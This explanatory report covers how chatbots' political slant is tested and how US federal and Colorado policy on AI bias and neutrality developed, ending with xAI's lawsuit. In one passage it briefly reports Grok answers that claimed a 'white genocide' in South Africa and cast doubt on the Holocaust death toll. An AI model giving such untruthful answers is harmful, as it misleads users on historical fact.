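Researchers can collect far more answers if they use a program to read them. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) took 3,916 writing requests from real conversations with chatbots and replaced their subjects with 212 political issues. One request asked for "a very bad and chaotic rap". They framed each issue in neutral, positive and negative terms, which produced 2.49 million prompts.

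They ran a sample of these prompts on eight models. One of the eight, Llama-3.1 70B, then sorted all the answers into five stances, from entirely in favour to entirely against, with a separate label for refusals. A model counted as having a default stance on an issue if at least half its answers to neutral prompts about it fell into the same category.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had a default stance on 180 of the 212 issues. It was neutral on 69 of these and for or against on the other 111. The issues included some, such as domestic violence and white supremacy, on which few people want a chatbot to be neutral. The researchers therefore compared the models with American voters on 20 issues, and all eight models were much closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

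OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test in which a model grades open-ended answers against written standards. The test has about 500 prompts covering 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, for example, a neutral version asks what role the border plays, while a charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded". The grader looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason. A neutral model would reason with the same objectivity however the user phrased the question.

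Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored as high as 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The company's own reference answers did not score zero either. Bias was rare on neutral or mildly slanted prompts and moderate on charged ones, and charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity the most.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of all ChatGPT answers, including those about recipes and computer code, showed signs of political bias. If one answer in 200 is about politics, up to 2% of political answers could show bias under this estimate.

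### The Washington Post's test and its replication

In mid-2026 The Washington Post put about 30 political questions to six chatbots and recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Answers that gave both counted as neutral. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, compared with 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative, gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers.

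The Post had told the chatbots to answer in no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, an article on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to repeat the test with and without these restrictions. The results were similar to the Post's with the restrictions and very different without them.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
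|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No word limit or other instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Fringe questions removed as well | 16% | 0% |

It is hard to give both sides of a debate in 30 words. Another instruction told the model not to give "the essay" a title. The LessWrong author suspects that the word "essay" encouraged the model to argue for one side, though that effect was within the margin of error.

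The author counted a question as fringe unless at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This rule excluded a question about using the military to conquer territory for resources, on which a chatbot that argued only against conquest would not show much of a preference for Democrats.

However, counting arguments can also miss a slant, because an answer may present both sides and then plainly favour one. When the author had models grade the remaining answers for overall leaning, 67% of GPT-5.5's were rated at least somewhat left of centre, though only 11% were solidly left. Of Claude's, 81% were rated even-handed. The Post exaggerated the slant people would see in ordinary use, but GPT-5.5 did have one.

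### The same companies on different tests

The tests also rank companies differently.

| Company | Perceived slant, 2025 | Even-handedness in Anthropic's test, 2025 | Only left-leaning arguments in the Post's test, 2026 | Consistent tone in the religion-style pairs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Least | 97% | 7% | 40.5% |
| OpenAI | Most | 89% | 80% | 38.0% |
| xAI | Second most | 96% | 40% | 25.2% and 47.4% |
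| DeepSeek | Near neutral | Not tested | 70% | 33.2% |

Google's models do well on all of these tests, which is decent evidence that they are more balanced than most. xAI's results are much less consistent. Its models seemed strongly left-leaning to ordinary readers, yet did nearly as well as Google's on Anthropic's test. A model can give a clear opinion when asked for one and still write equally good essays for both parties. The companies also released new models between these tests, so some of the differences may reflect real changes in the models.

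A vendor that can choose its test can probably find one it passes. An official who receives a score of 96% therefore needs to know what the vendor counted.

### When the evidence favours one side

Suppose a tester asks for two persuasive essays, one arguing that human activity is warming the planet and one arguing that it isn't. The evidence for the first is far stronger. Anthropic's grader checks whether the evidence in both answers is similarly strong, so a model that reports the evidence honestly could lose marks. It could score better by omitting good evidence from the first essay or overstating weak evidence in the second. Anthropic also wants Claude to stay accurate on every topic, and to offer several perspectives where experts or the public lack a consensus. The problem arises when a tester applies a measure designed for contested questions to one that the evidence has largely settled.

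The same problem affects tests that count one-sided answers. Suppose a test has 80 questions about values and 20 with factual answers. The evidence supports the left's usual position on 14 of the factual questions and the right's on six. The tester subtracts the number of right-only answers from the number of left-only answers to get a slant score.

| Model | What it does | Slant score | Misleading answers on factual questions |
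|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gives both sides on values and follows the evidence on facts | 14 − 6 = 8 left | 0 |
| B | Treats both sides as equally credible on everything | 0 | 20 |
| C | Treats both sides as equally credible on facts, but argues for the left on eight questions about values | 8 left | 20 |

Model B gets a perfect score by misleading people about 20 facts. Models A and C get the same score, although A does nothing wrong and C is biased and inaccurate. If the tester had picked factual questions where the evidence mostly supported the right, model A would have appeared to lean right without changing.

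Some of the Post's questions seem to have caused this problem. The LessWrong author argues that there is ample evidence that tariffs tend to do harm, and that most Republicans used to cite it proudly. A chatbot that reports this evidence now looks left-leaning because the Republican Party changed its position.

Some left-leaning answers are still not neutral. Evidence can show whether the death penalty deters murder, but not whether a murderer deserves to die. An answer that gives only the case for abolition takes a side on that moral question, even if its statistics are good.

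Forum AI, which evaluates chatbots, examined accuracy and bias together in a study of more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), answers about elections from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time. Nearly 36% contained a factual error. The 90% figure doesn't show how many answers were accurate but slanted, or balanced but wrong, which need different corrections.

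### Whether training for truth changes political slant

If models gave left-leaning answers simply because those answers were accurate, training a model to be more truthful might make it lean further left. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested part of this idea in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They used reward models, programs that score answers during post-training so that a chatbot learns which kinds to produce.

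The researchers trained reward models of three sizes on four collections of true and false statements, covering science, common misconceptions, facts from Wikipedia and everyday knowledge. Each model learned to score true statements above false ones. Very little of this material was political, and the researchers removed what they found. They then had the models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each pair containing a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic.

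The left-leaning statements got higher scores on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of reward model size and collection. Larger reward models usually leaned further left. The preference was strong on labour unions but reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

This surprising result doesn't show that the left is correct more often, because many political statements are about what a government should do and are not true or false in the way a statement about photosynthesis is. The reward models may have learned to recognise a style that true statements share with left-leaning ones. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a much simpler program that looked only at short runs of words. Style seemed a likely explanation for one of the four collections but a poor one for the other three, so the cause remains unknown.

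The experiment has other limits. A language model wrote the political statements, and may have written better ones for one side. The reward models were small by current standards, and the researchers did not use them to train a chatbot. To find out whether accuracy makes today's chatbots lean left, researchers would need to train copies of the same chatbot, some on facts and others on unrelated material, and compare their slant.

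Later work has focused on the source of the slant. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) finds that models' political behaviour closely tracks the politics of their training text, and leaves the link between political stances and factuality to future research. David Rozado, who has published many tests of chatbots' politics, found that models lean left even before post-training, but more mildly than finished chatbots. Fulay and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models before post-training were further to the right. The findings differ on where models start, but both suggest that post-training moves them left. Accuracy and the preferences of the people who rate answers could each explain some of that shift.

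### Models that grade other models

Most of these tests use a language model as the grader because having people read thousands of essays is too expensive. Models grade consistently. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair was even-handed, while human graders agreed 85% of the time.

But graders who share a bias will agree with each other and still be wrong. If every grader regards a mildly left-leaning answer as common sense, all of them will miss the slant. Graders can also make the opposite error and find a left-leaning slant in a neutral answer. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models asked to classify news articles by their politics often labelled neutral ones as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left articles and only 2% of far-right ones.

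Graders may also apply the same instructions differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 and Claude disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. If graders read the instructions this way, a model could politely avoid one side's requests and still count as even-handed.

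Graders do better on narrower questions. It is much easier to say whether an essay supports capitalism than whether it treats capitalism fairly. For IssueBench, two researchers labelled the stance of 500 answers and disagreed about only 14. The grading model hardly ever confused support with opposition, although it often confused answers that took only one side with answers that mostly took one side.

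Another difficulty arises when a company uses its own model as the grader, because the grader may have learned the same idea of a good answer as the model it is judging. OpenAI used GPT-5 to grade GPT-5. Phan and colleagues trained their model with Gemini as the judge and used GPT-5.5 for the final test, and they report that other judges ranked the models in the same order. This design is better, but it can't rule out a bias that all the judges share.

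### Whose centre, and which topics

Anthropic and OpenAI concentrated on American politics. A chatbot that explains the advantages of public health care may seem left-leaning in Texas and unremarkable in Britain, where Conservative governments have run a public health service for decades. A company that sells one model in both countries can't make it centrist in both. The company could adjust answers to each user's country, but then users in different countries would get different accounts of the same policy.

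Even within one country, the political centre depends on whose views the tester counts. Most Americans have supported the death penalty for decades, so a model that gives equal space to both sides is to the left of the average voter. A tester who wants models to match public opinion would give it a lower score, but one who wants equal treatment would not.

The choice of topics can change a result as much as any of this. In *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that models showed a stronger political lean on highly polarized topics and were close to neutral on others. A tester could therefore make a model look more neutral by adding questions on less polarized topics, such as road repairs. Anthropic gave every topic equal weight, but suggests that an ideal test might give more weight to the topics the public cares about most.

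Removing fringe questions similarly ties the test to current party opinion. The LessWrong post's 30% rule is a sensible way to exclude questions on which the parties broadly agree. But if a third of Republicans came to support military conquest next year, the question would return to the test, and a chatbot that still argued only against conquest would appear to have moved left.

The wording of a question can also determine the result. One of the Post's questions asked whether the government should decide what colleges teach or "academic freedom" should prevail. Many conservatives would say they support academic freedom too. A good test would use wording that both sides accept, or include one version from each side.

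### What a convincing test would need

A convincing test would begin with a published definition of neutrality and a list of topics that people from both parties had approved before seeing any results. The testers would take their prompts from real conversations, try several wordings of each, and report how much the answers varied. They would test the version of the model that users get, including its system prompt. They would also continue some conversations beyond the first reply, which Anthropic's test did not do.

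Evaluators would mark answers to factual questions against an answer key and answers to value questions for balance, so that a model could not improve its score by treating a settled fact as an open question. For paired prompts, they would publish the gap between the two sides as well as the average.

The testers would need to check the graders' judgments against those of Democrats and Republicans who had read a sample of the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. They could also include models with a known slant, because a good score means very little on a test that can't tell such models apart. Rozado included two such chatbots, called Leftwing GPT and Rightwing GPT, and the method mostly placed them correctly.

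Some of the test questions would have to stay secret, because a vendor that knew them could train a model to do well on those and little else. Phan and colleagues sharply raised their model's scores on two measures using only about 500 training prompts for each. Their model had not simply memorised answers, since it also improved on some tests unlike the training.

Even a test like this would support only a limited claim, such as that readers from both parties saw little slant in one model version's answers on 100 American topics. It would not show why any slant existed. The federal neutrality principle mainly concerns judgments that developers encode intentionally, so an agency that suspected a violation would also need to see the developer's instructions and training records.

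## How US federal policy moved from preventing bias to requiring neutrality

In 2023, federal officials mostly used "bias" to mean that a system treated people worse because of their race, sex or disability, but by 2025 they mostly meant that a chatbot's answers favoured an ideology. As the meaning changed, federal agencies gained the power to ask vendors for some of the records they would need to find out why a model is slanted.

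### The 2023 order and its revocation

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, on October 30, 2023. One of its guiding principles was that AI policy should advance equity and civil rights. It told the attorney general to coordinate enforcement of civil rights laws against algorithmic discrimination, and the Labor Department to advise federal contractors on using AI in hiring without discriminating. It also asked housing officials to issue guidance on programs that screen tenants, and encouraged financial regulators to have lenders check their models for bias.

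These instructions mainly concerned systems that score people. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and it called for research on labelling AI-made images and text. It did not set rules for what a chatbot should say about race or require developers to remove misinformation.

In March 2024 the White House budget office turned the order into rules for the government's own systems. An agency that used AI in ways that affected people's rights had to test whether the AI produced unfair differences between groups, and reduce any discrimination the tests found. If the agency could not meet the minimum standards by December 2024, it had to stop using the system unless it obtained an extension or a waiver. The agency was responsible for this work, though it would often need the vendor's help.

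President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The revocation cancelled presidential instructions to the executive branch but did not repeal Title VII or any other discrimination statute. The budget office's replacement rules of April 2025 still required agencies to test "high-impact" systems before using them.

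### The Action Plan and the risk framework

The administration published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, the day Trump signed the order on "woke AI". According to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, under the plan, AI the government buys must reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas", and NIST must remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI risk framework.

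NIST has apparently not finished the revision. A March presentation (NIST, 2026) listed it among the agency's tasks. In August, NIST's web page for the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) still described a revised version as "in progress", and there has been no sign of a release since.

The revision's effect depends on what NIST deletes. The 2023 framework recommends diversity in the teams that assess risks, and the plan's instruction clearly covers that recommendation. But the framework also lists fairness, "with harmful bias managed", among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST could drop the words "diversity, equity and inclusion" and still advise a hospital to check whether its program works as well for Black patients as for white ones. If it dropped that advice too, companies would lose a method for finding mistakes, and the health-care study showed how useful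 that method can be.

Under the plan, the government still judges what models say. The same NIST presentation includes an instruction to study leading Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". To do this, NIST's staff have to decide which claims are propaganda and which omissions are censorship. Most Americans would support checking Chinese models for propaganda, but doing so requires the same kind of judgment as identifying misinformation.

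### The order's two principles

Executive Order 14319, the order on "woke AI", requires agency heads to buy only language models "developed in accordance with" the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The requirement would apply, for example, to a chatbot that the Labor Department buys and its staff ask about the minimum wage.

- **A plain fact.** An official asks what the federal minimum wage was in 2010. The truth-seeking principle requires the right answer, $7.25 an hour.
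- **A disputed finding.** The official asks whether raising the minimum wage costs jobs. Economists disagree about when it does and by how much, so the model has to acknowledge the uncertainty.
- **A requested opinion.** The official asks for a speech in favour of a higher minimum wage. The model can write a one-sided speech, because the user prompted the judgment.
- **A hidden instruction.** The developer has secretly told the model to favour a higher minimum wage whenever the subject comes up. This is what the neutrality principle forbids.
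- **A published instruction.** The developer gives the model the same instruction but posts it where users can easily find it. The judgment is now "readily accessible to the end user", so the exception seems to cover it.

The last example is less certain than it looks because the exception applies only to the sentence about what developers intentionally encode. The sentence before it requires models to be neutral tools that do not "manipulate responses", and has no exception, so an official could argue that a published instruction still makes the model manipulative. But the developer has the better argument, because the White House told the budget office to accept disclosure as a way of complying, which would be pointless if disclosure excused nothing.

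It is also unclear who has to see the disclosure. If a vendor sends its system prompt only to the agency's contracting officer, the official who asks about wages might never know it exists. Publishing the prompt would be less risky for the vendor.

### What the budget office memorandum asks for

The order gave the budget office 120 days to explain how agencies should apply the principles. The office took three weeks longer and issued memorandum M-26-04 on December 11, 2025. (On the same day Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which was aimed at state AI laws.) Under the memorandum, agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

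1. an acceptable use policy, which describes what customers can and can't do with the model;
2. a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, known risks and test scores;
3. resources for users, such as tutorials;
4. a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox.

A vendor could supply all four without testing for political slant. Large developers already publish most of this material for their ordinary customers.

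If agencies think a particular use requires it, they can also ask vendors about training, system prompts, content filters, and the methods and results of any bias tests they have run. Vought suggests that public-facing chatbots may need extra documentation, and notes that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. Agencies should avoid making vendors reveal sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

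One optional request concerns changes made to comply with the rules of any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". That includes Colorado and California as well as the European Union and China. A developer that adjusted its model to satisfy a state's bias law might have to tell the agency, though the memorandum does not forbid the adjustment. A buyer who wants to know whether politicians have influenced a model should care about federal politicians too, so the request is lopsided in leaving out changes made to please the White House. The agency might still learn of such changes from the system prompt or the training records.

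The memorandum's only severe penalty is contract termination for vendors that refuse to correct a violation. Agencies must describe the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment", which makes it easier to end a contract in such cases. Under the order, a vendor must have a reasonable period to correct the violation, and it pays the cost of removing the model if the agency then ends the contract. The word "material" also creates a risk under the False Claims Act, because a company that knowingly makes a false statement material to a federal payment can owe triple damages.

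Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and include a process for staff to report violations. They should also add the requirements to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. The memorandum exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the requirements to them as well. The memorandum expires on December 11, 2027, unless the budget director extends it.

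### Disclosure without a test

The memorandum doesn't specify how neutral a model has to be, and vendors have no equivalent of the four-fifths rule for hiring tests. Suppose a Labor Department official gets a one-sided answer about the minimum wage and reports it. The vendor asks the same question 100 times and finds that eight answers are one-sided. The memorandum doesn't specify whether eight is a violation, or whether reducing the number to three would correct the problem.

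The budget office had good reason not to set a required score. The order directed it to avoid "over-prescription", and the existing tests give such different results that any single threshold would have been arbitrary. If the required score had been 90%, most leading models would have passed Anthropic's paired test, but none would have passed the test of tone by Phan and colleagues.

However, vendors largely assess themselves. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, supports the memorandum's aims but objects that it sets no minimum level of detail for the documents and does not call for independent testing. Hickok has interviewed more than 20 public purchasing officials, all of whom wanted stronger evaluations for AI than for ordinary software.

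Hickok's most telling example is Grok. Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, joined a coalition that told the budget office Grok was neither objective nor neutral. The coalition pointed to answers claiming a "white genocide" in South Africa and others casting doubt on the Holocaust's death toll. The Holocaust answers concern historical accuracy, which the truth-seeking principle covers by name. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". As of March 2026, according to Hickok, the administration had imposed none on xAI and was expanding its use of Grok.

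This does not prove favouritism, because the offending answers may have come from the public version of Grok or from a model xAI has since replaced, and xAI's main government contract predates the memorandum. But the case is a fair test of whether officials apply the principles to friends as well as opponents. If they did, they would at least have asked xAI for an explanation and published the answer.

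### A contract clause in three versions

The General Services Administration (GSA) tried to turn the principles into standard terms in the contracts it negotiates for other agencies. It rewrote the terms twice in seven months.

| | March 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the contractor must do | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure the system follows the principles | Ensure that it does | Use "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
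| Ban on ideological manipulation | Yes, naming DEI | Yes, naming no ideology | Removed |
| Cost to the contractor if the agency ends the contract for a violation | Reasonable removal costs, with no cap | Capped at a share of the contract's value, set by the contracting officer | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), banned contractors from intentionally encoding ideological judgments but, unlike the president's order, made no exception for judgments that users request or can readily see. Read literally, the draft would have treated an openly published instruction to favour a higher minimum wage the same as a hidden one. It also restored the words "such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion", which the budget office had dropped three months earlier.

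GSA also reserved the right to test each system with its own benchmarks and keep them secret. Secrecy stops vendors from training a model to pass, but a vendor that failed could not tell whether the questions were fair. GSA partly addressed this in June with a revised proposal that would require it to reveal its benchmarks if it relied on them to take action against a contractor (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*).

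The June draft no longer mentioned DEI, but it made the neutrality duty harder to meet by requiring contractors to guarantee neutrality, when previously they only had to try to achieve it. Pullin and colleagues add that the draft listed ways in which a contractor might introduce ideology, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and system prompts.

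Contractors objected that many of them control none of these things. A company that builds a benefits chatbot on someone else's model can write the system prompt, but it didn't choose the training text and can't inspect it. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, said in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that its members could follow every instruction and still be liable for how the underlying model behaved. It also said that "neutral, nonpartisan" and "ideological dogmas" were subjective terms with no testable criteria, and asked GSA to replace them with objective criteria or an established testing method.

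GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, which sells data software to the government, wanted the agency to withdraw the rule. The chipmaker Nvidia warned that the draft would shut out open models, because their publishers may have no dealings with the government, which would leave nobody to sign the required terms. These companies had commercial reasons to want lighter duties, but their point about control is sound, because a penalty can't change the behaviour of a company that has no power over the model.

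GSA released the third version at the end of September. The agency removed the ban on partisan or ideological judgments and most mentions of the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The contractor must still report within seven days any change that materially increases bias in the model's answers, and the government can suspend use of the model at any time. Industry groups had asked for some of the changes (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

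The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, as a "class deviation", which lets an agency depart from the normal purchasing regulations before it completes a formal rule. The clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or replaces it with one. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA planned to add the clause on November 6 to the Multiple Award Schedule, its large catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts.

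The president's order and the budget office's memorandum still require contracts to address both principles, but GSA's standard clause has dropped most of the wording on neutrality. Contractors must still supply documents about the principles on request. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Will that the changes show "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". An agency that wants an enforceable promise of political neutrality will probably have to write its own clause.

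### Anthropic and the word "woke"

The most public fight between the government and an AI company in 2026 was over the Pentagon's use of AI, not neutrality. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not agree to their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without human control. In late February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company".

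The disputed terms concerned what the military could do with the model, not how Claude answers questions about abortion or taxes, and officials did not need a finding of political slant to end the relationship. Anthropic's restrictions do rest on values, as does the Pentagon's view that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military can carry out. Someone could take either side regardless of their views on DEI.

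The dispute may have influenced the contract clause. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* places the March draft just after the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". That draft would have licensed agencies to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the systems from refusing requests because of a company's discretionary policies. GSA removed both terms in June. They were separate from the neutrality provisions, and a model could satisfy either set while violating the other.

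Still, the episode shows how loosely officials can use the word "woke." If they can apply it to a refusal to support autonomous weapons, a vendor has reason to worry about how they might interpret "ideological" in a contract.

### What a government may demand as a buyer

A government department can refuse to buy a chatbot whose answers to staff include political lectures, just as a public school can choose one history textbook over another. The constitutional problem arises when the government uses the purchase to influence what the company tells everyone else.

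The Supreme Court has mostly worked out this distinction in cases about grants. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), it let the government fund family planning projects on condition that they did not counsel patients about abortion, though clinics could still give that advice through separate projects with other money. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court struck down a rule requiring groups that received money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its money paid for but couldn't use it to control what the groups said outside the funded programme.

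These cases suggest that the government can set terms for the chatbots it uses. If the Labor Department requires its chatbot to present both sides of the minimum wage debate, the vendor can comply with a system prompt used only for that department. The budget office's memorandum lists customisable instructions among the features agencies can ask about. But if the department refused to buy from any company whose public chatbot favoured a higher minimum wage, it would be using the contract to control speech it had not paid for.

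The order falls somewhere between these cases. It does not address what companies sell to the public, but it covers how a model was "developed". A vendor can change system prompts and filters for one customer, but a developer usually trains one expensive model and sells it to everyone. Retraining that model to satisfy a federal agency would probably change the answers other customers get too, as the Brennan Center feared.

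A defender of the order can reply that this happens with every large customer. When the government buys millions of low-emission cars, manufacturers change the cars they offer everyone, and nobody calls that coercion. The vendor is also free to build a separate model or turn down the sale. This reply is strong if officials care only about the product they are buying, but weaker if they say they want more. At the signing, Trump addressed remarks about "Marxism" to all American companies, and a court could treat them as evidence that the purchasing rule had a wider purpose.

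The vagueness of words like "neutral" may be less of a legal problem than vendors hope. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a law that told officials to consider "general standards of decency" when awarding arts grants. It said the government can be less precise when it acts as a patron than when it punishes people, but that it would face a different case if officials used subjective criteria to penalise disfavoured viewpoints. An order that names one ideology as a dogma is closer to that case than a general demand for balance is.

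Punishing an existing contractor for its opinions is harder to defend. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas county ended a rubbish hauler's contract after he criticised its officials. The Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation, though the government can still win by showing that it would have ended the contract anyway. The decision did not cover first-time bidders, who may be the easiest to pressure.

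Anthropic made a similar argument after the Pentagon declared it a risk to the military's supply chain. In March 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The following month an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. These early rulings concerned punishment for a company's speech and did not decide whether agencies can require neutral models.

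A contract puts more pressure on a company when more money is at stake. xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply Grok for 42 cents per agency over 18 months, and OpenAI charged $1, so neither company would lose much revenue if its deal ended. The defence contracts worth up to $200 million are a stronger incentive, as is the hope of larger ones. The quizzes that Brookings reported show little sign that the order has changed the answers the public gets.

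A company that adjusts its model to avoid losing a federal contract has no cancellation to challenge in court. Even a company that does lose a contract may struggle to prove why. The government has published no threshold for neutrality, so an official who dislikes a vendor's public statements can cite slant in its model's answers as the reason instead. The vendor then has no passing score to show in its defense.

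## The legal fight over Colorado's AI discrimination law

Federal officials can refuse to buy a model, but that gives them no power over state laws. To stop Colorado's AI discrimination law, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against it, and the FTC proposed that a company that obeys such a law may be deceiving its customers. Colorado has since replaced the law, but both disputes continue.

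### What the 2024 law required

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, put duties on developers, the companies that make AI systems, and deployers, the companies that use them on people. If the warehouse company had bought its interviewing program from a software firm, the firm would have been the developer and the warehouse company the deployer.

Both had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The developer's other duties, which xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) sets out in detail, mostly concerned disclosure. A developer had to:

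- give deployers documents on its training data, its tests for discrimination and what it had done to reduce the risk;
- publish a summary of how it managed those risks;
- warn the state attorney general and known deployers within 90 days of learning that its system had probably caused discrimination.

Deployers had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact, and tell people when a system played a part in an important decision about them (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it.

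The act defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" based on a protected characteristic and caused by using an AI system. The definition excluded systems that a company used for the "sole purpose" of expanding a pool of applicants, customers or participants to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. The warehouse company could therefore have used a program to place job advertisements where more women would see them. The exemption is harder to apply to a bank, because expanding its pool of customers could mean inviting more people from a neglected neighbourhood to apply or approving more of their loans.

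Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the act "with reservations", objecting that discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct while this one regulated results "regardless of intent". He overstated the contrast, since the Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) that Title VII covers hiring criteria that exclude one race without being related to the job, whatever the employer intended. Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have to enforce Colorado's act and defend it in court, called it "really problematic" in August 2025. That month the legislature postponed the act's start from February to June 30, 2026.

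### xAI's complaint

xAI sued Weiser on April 9, 2026. Its main argument was that the act compelled speech. The First Amendment stops the government from making people express its messages as well as from silencing theirs. In *Hurley* (1995), for example, the Supreme Court held that Massachusetts could not force the organisers of a Boston parade to include a group whose message they didn't want to convey.

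xAI compares building a model to organising such a parade. Suppose a model has learned to associate the Denver basketball player Nikola Jokić with the sport more strongly than Shai Gilgeous-Alexander of Oklahoma City, and so names Jokić as the best player. A developer from Oklahoma City could retrain it on chosen examples until it named Gilgeous-Alexander. xAI argues that such choices express the developer's views, and that Colorado would force it to make different ones. It might have to match every training sentence like "he worked as an engineer" with "she worked as an engineer". It adds that Grok's users have their own First Amendment right to receive the answers Grok would otherwise have given.

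xAI's claim that Grok is guided by "only evidence and reason" is in some tension with its claim that developers make "important value judgments at every stage". Both can be true, just as an encyclopedia editor checks facts and also decides which subjects deserve space. But if developers already make value judgments, xAI can't object to Colorado's rule merely on the grounds that it would bring values into a system that had none.

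xAI also accuses the state of viewpoint discrimination, which means restricting one side of a debate and not the other. California's deepfake law did this when it punished fake videos that hurt candidates but not those that helped them. xAI says that Colorado did the same by condemning unequal results in general and exempting those that served diversity. Courts almost always strike down a law that discriminates by viewpoint. To save it, the state would have to show that the law served a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and xAI argues that existing bans on intentional discrimination would restrict less speech. It also objects to the act's reach. A judge who had an AI system list the names, law schools and grades of applicants for a clerkship might be using a "high-risk" system, although making the list adds no bias.

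The vagueness claim rests on the principle that people must be able to tell what a law forbids. xAI asks how far back "historical discrimination" goes, and whether it includes the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the 19th century. It also calls "reasonable care" uncertain. The question about history is a good one, but the complaint about reasonable care is weaker because courts have applied that standard to drivers, doctors and manufacturers for generations.

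Finally, xAI argues that the act violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. It says a developer could keep pursuing the truth and risk penalties, or build a model to increase diversity and avoid them. But this overstates the exemption, which covered only systems whose sole purpose was to expand a pool. Grok writes emails, summarises documents and answers questions about history, so it could hardly have qualified.

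The remaining claims have less to do with values. xAI objects to having to publish reports about discrimination on Colorado's terms. It also objects that the law would apply to Colorado residents anywhere in the country. For example, xAI could be liable under Colorado law if a clinic in another state used Grok in a decision about a visiting Coloradan.

### The Justice Department's two claims

The Justice Department joined the case on April 24. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 allows it to join equal protection cases that the attorney general certifies as important. The department's complaint raises only equal protection claims and leaves the free speech claims to xAI.

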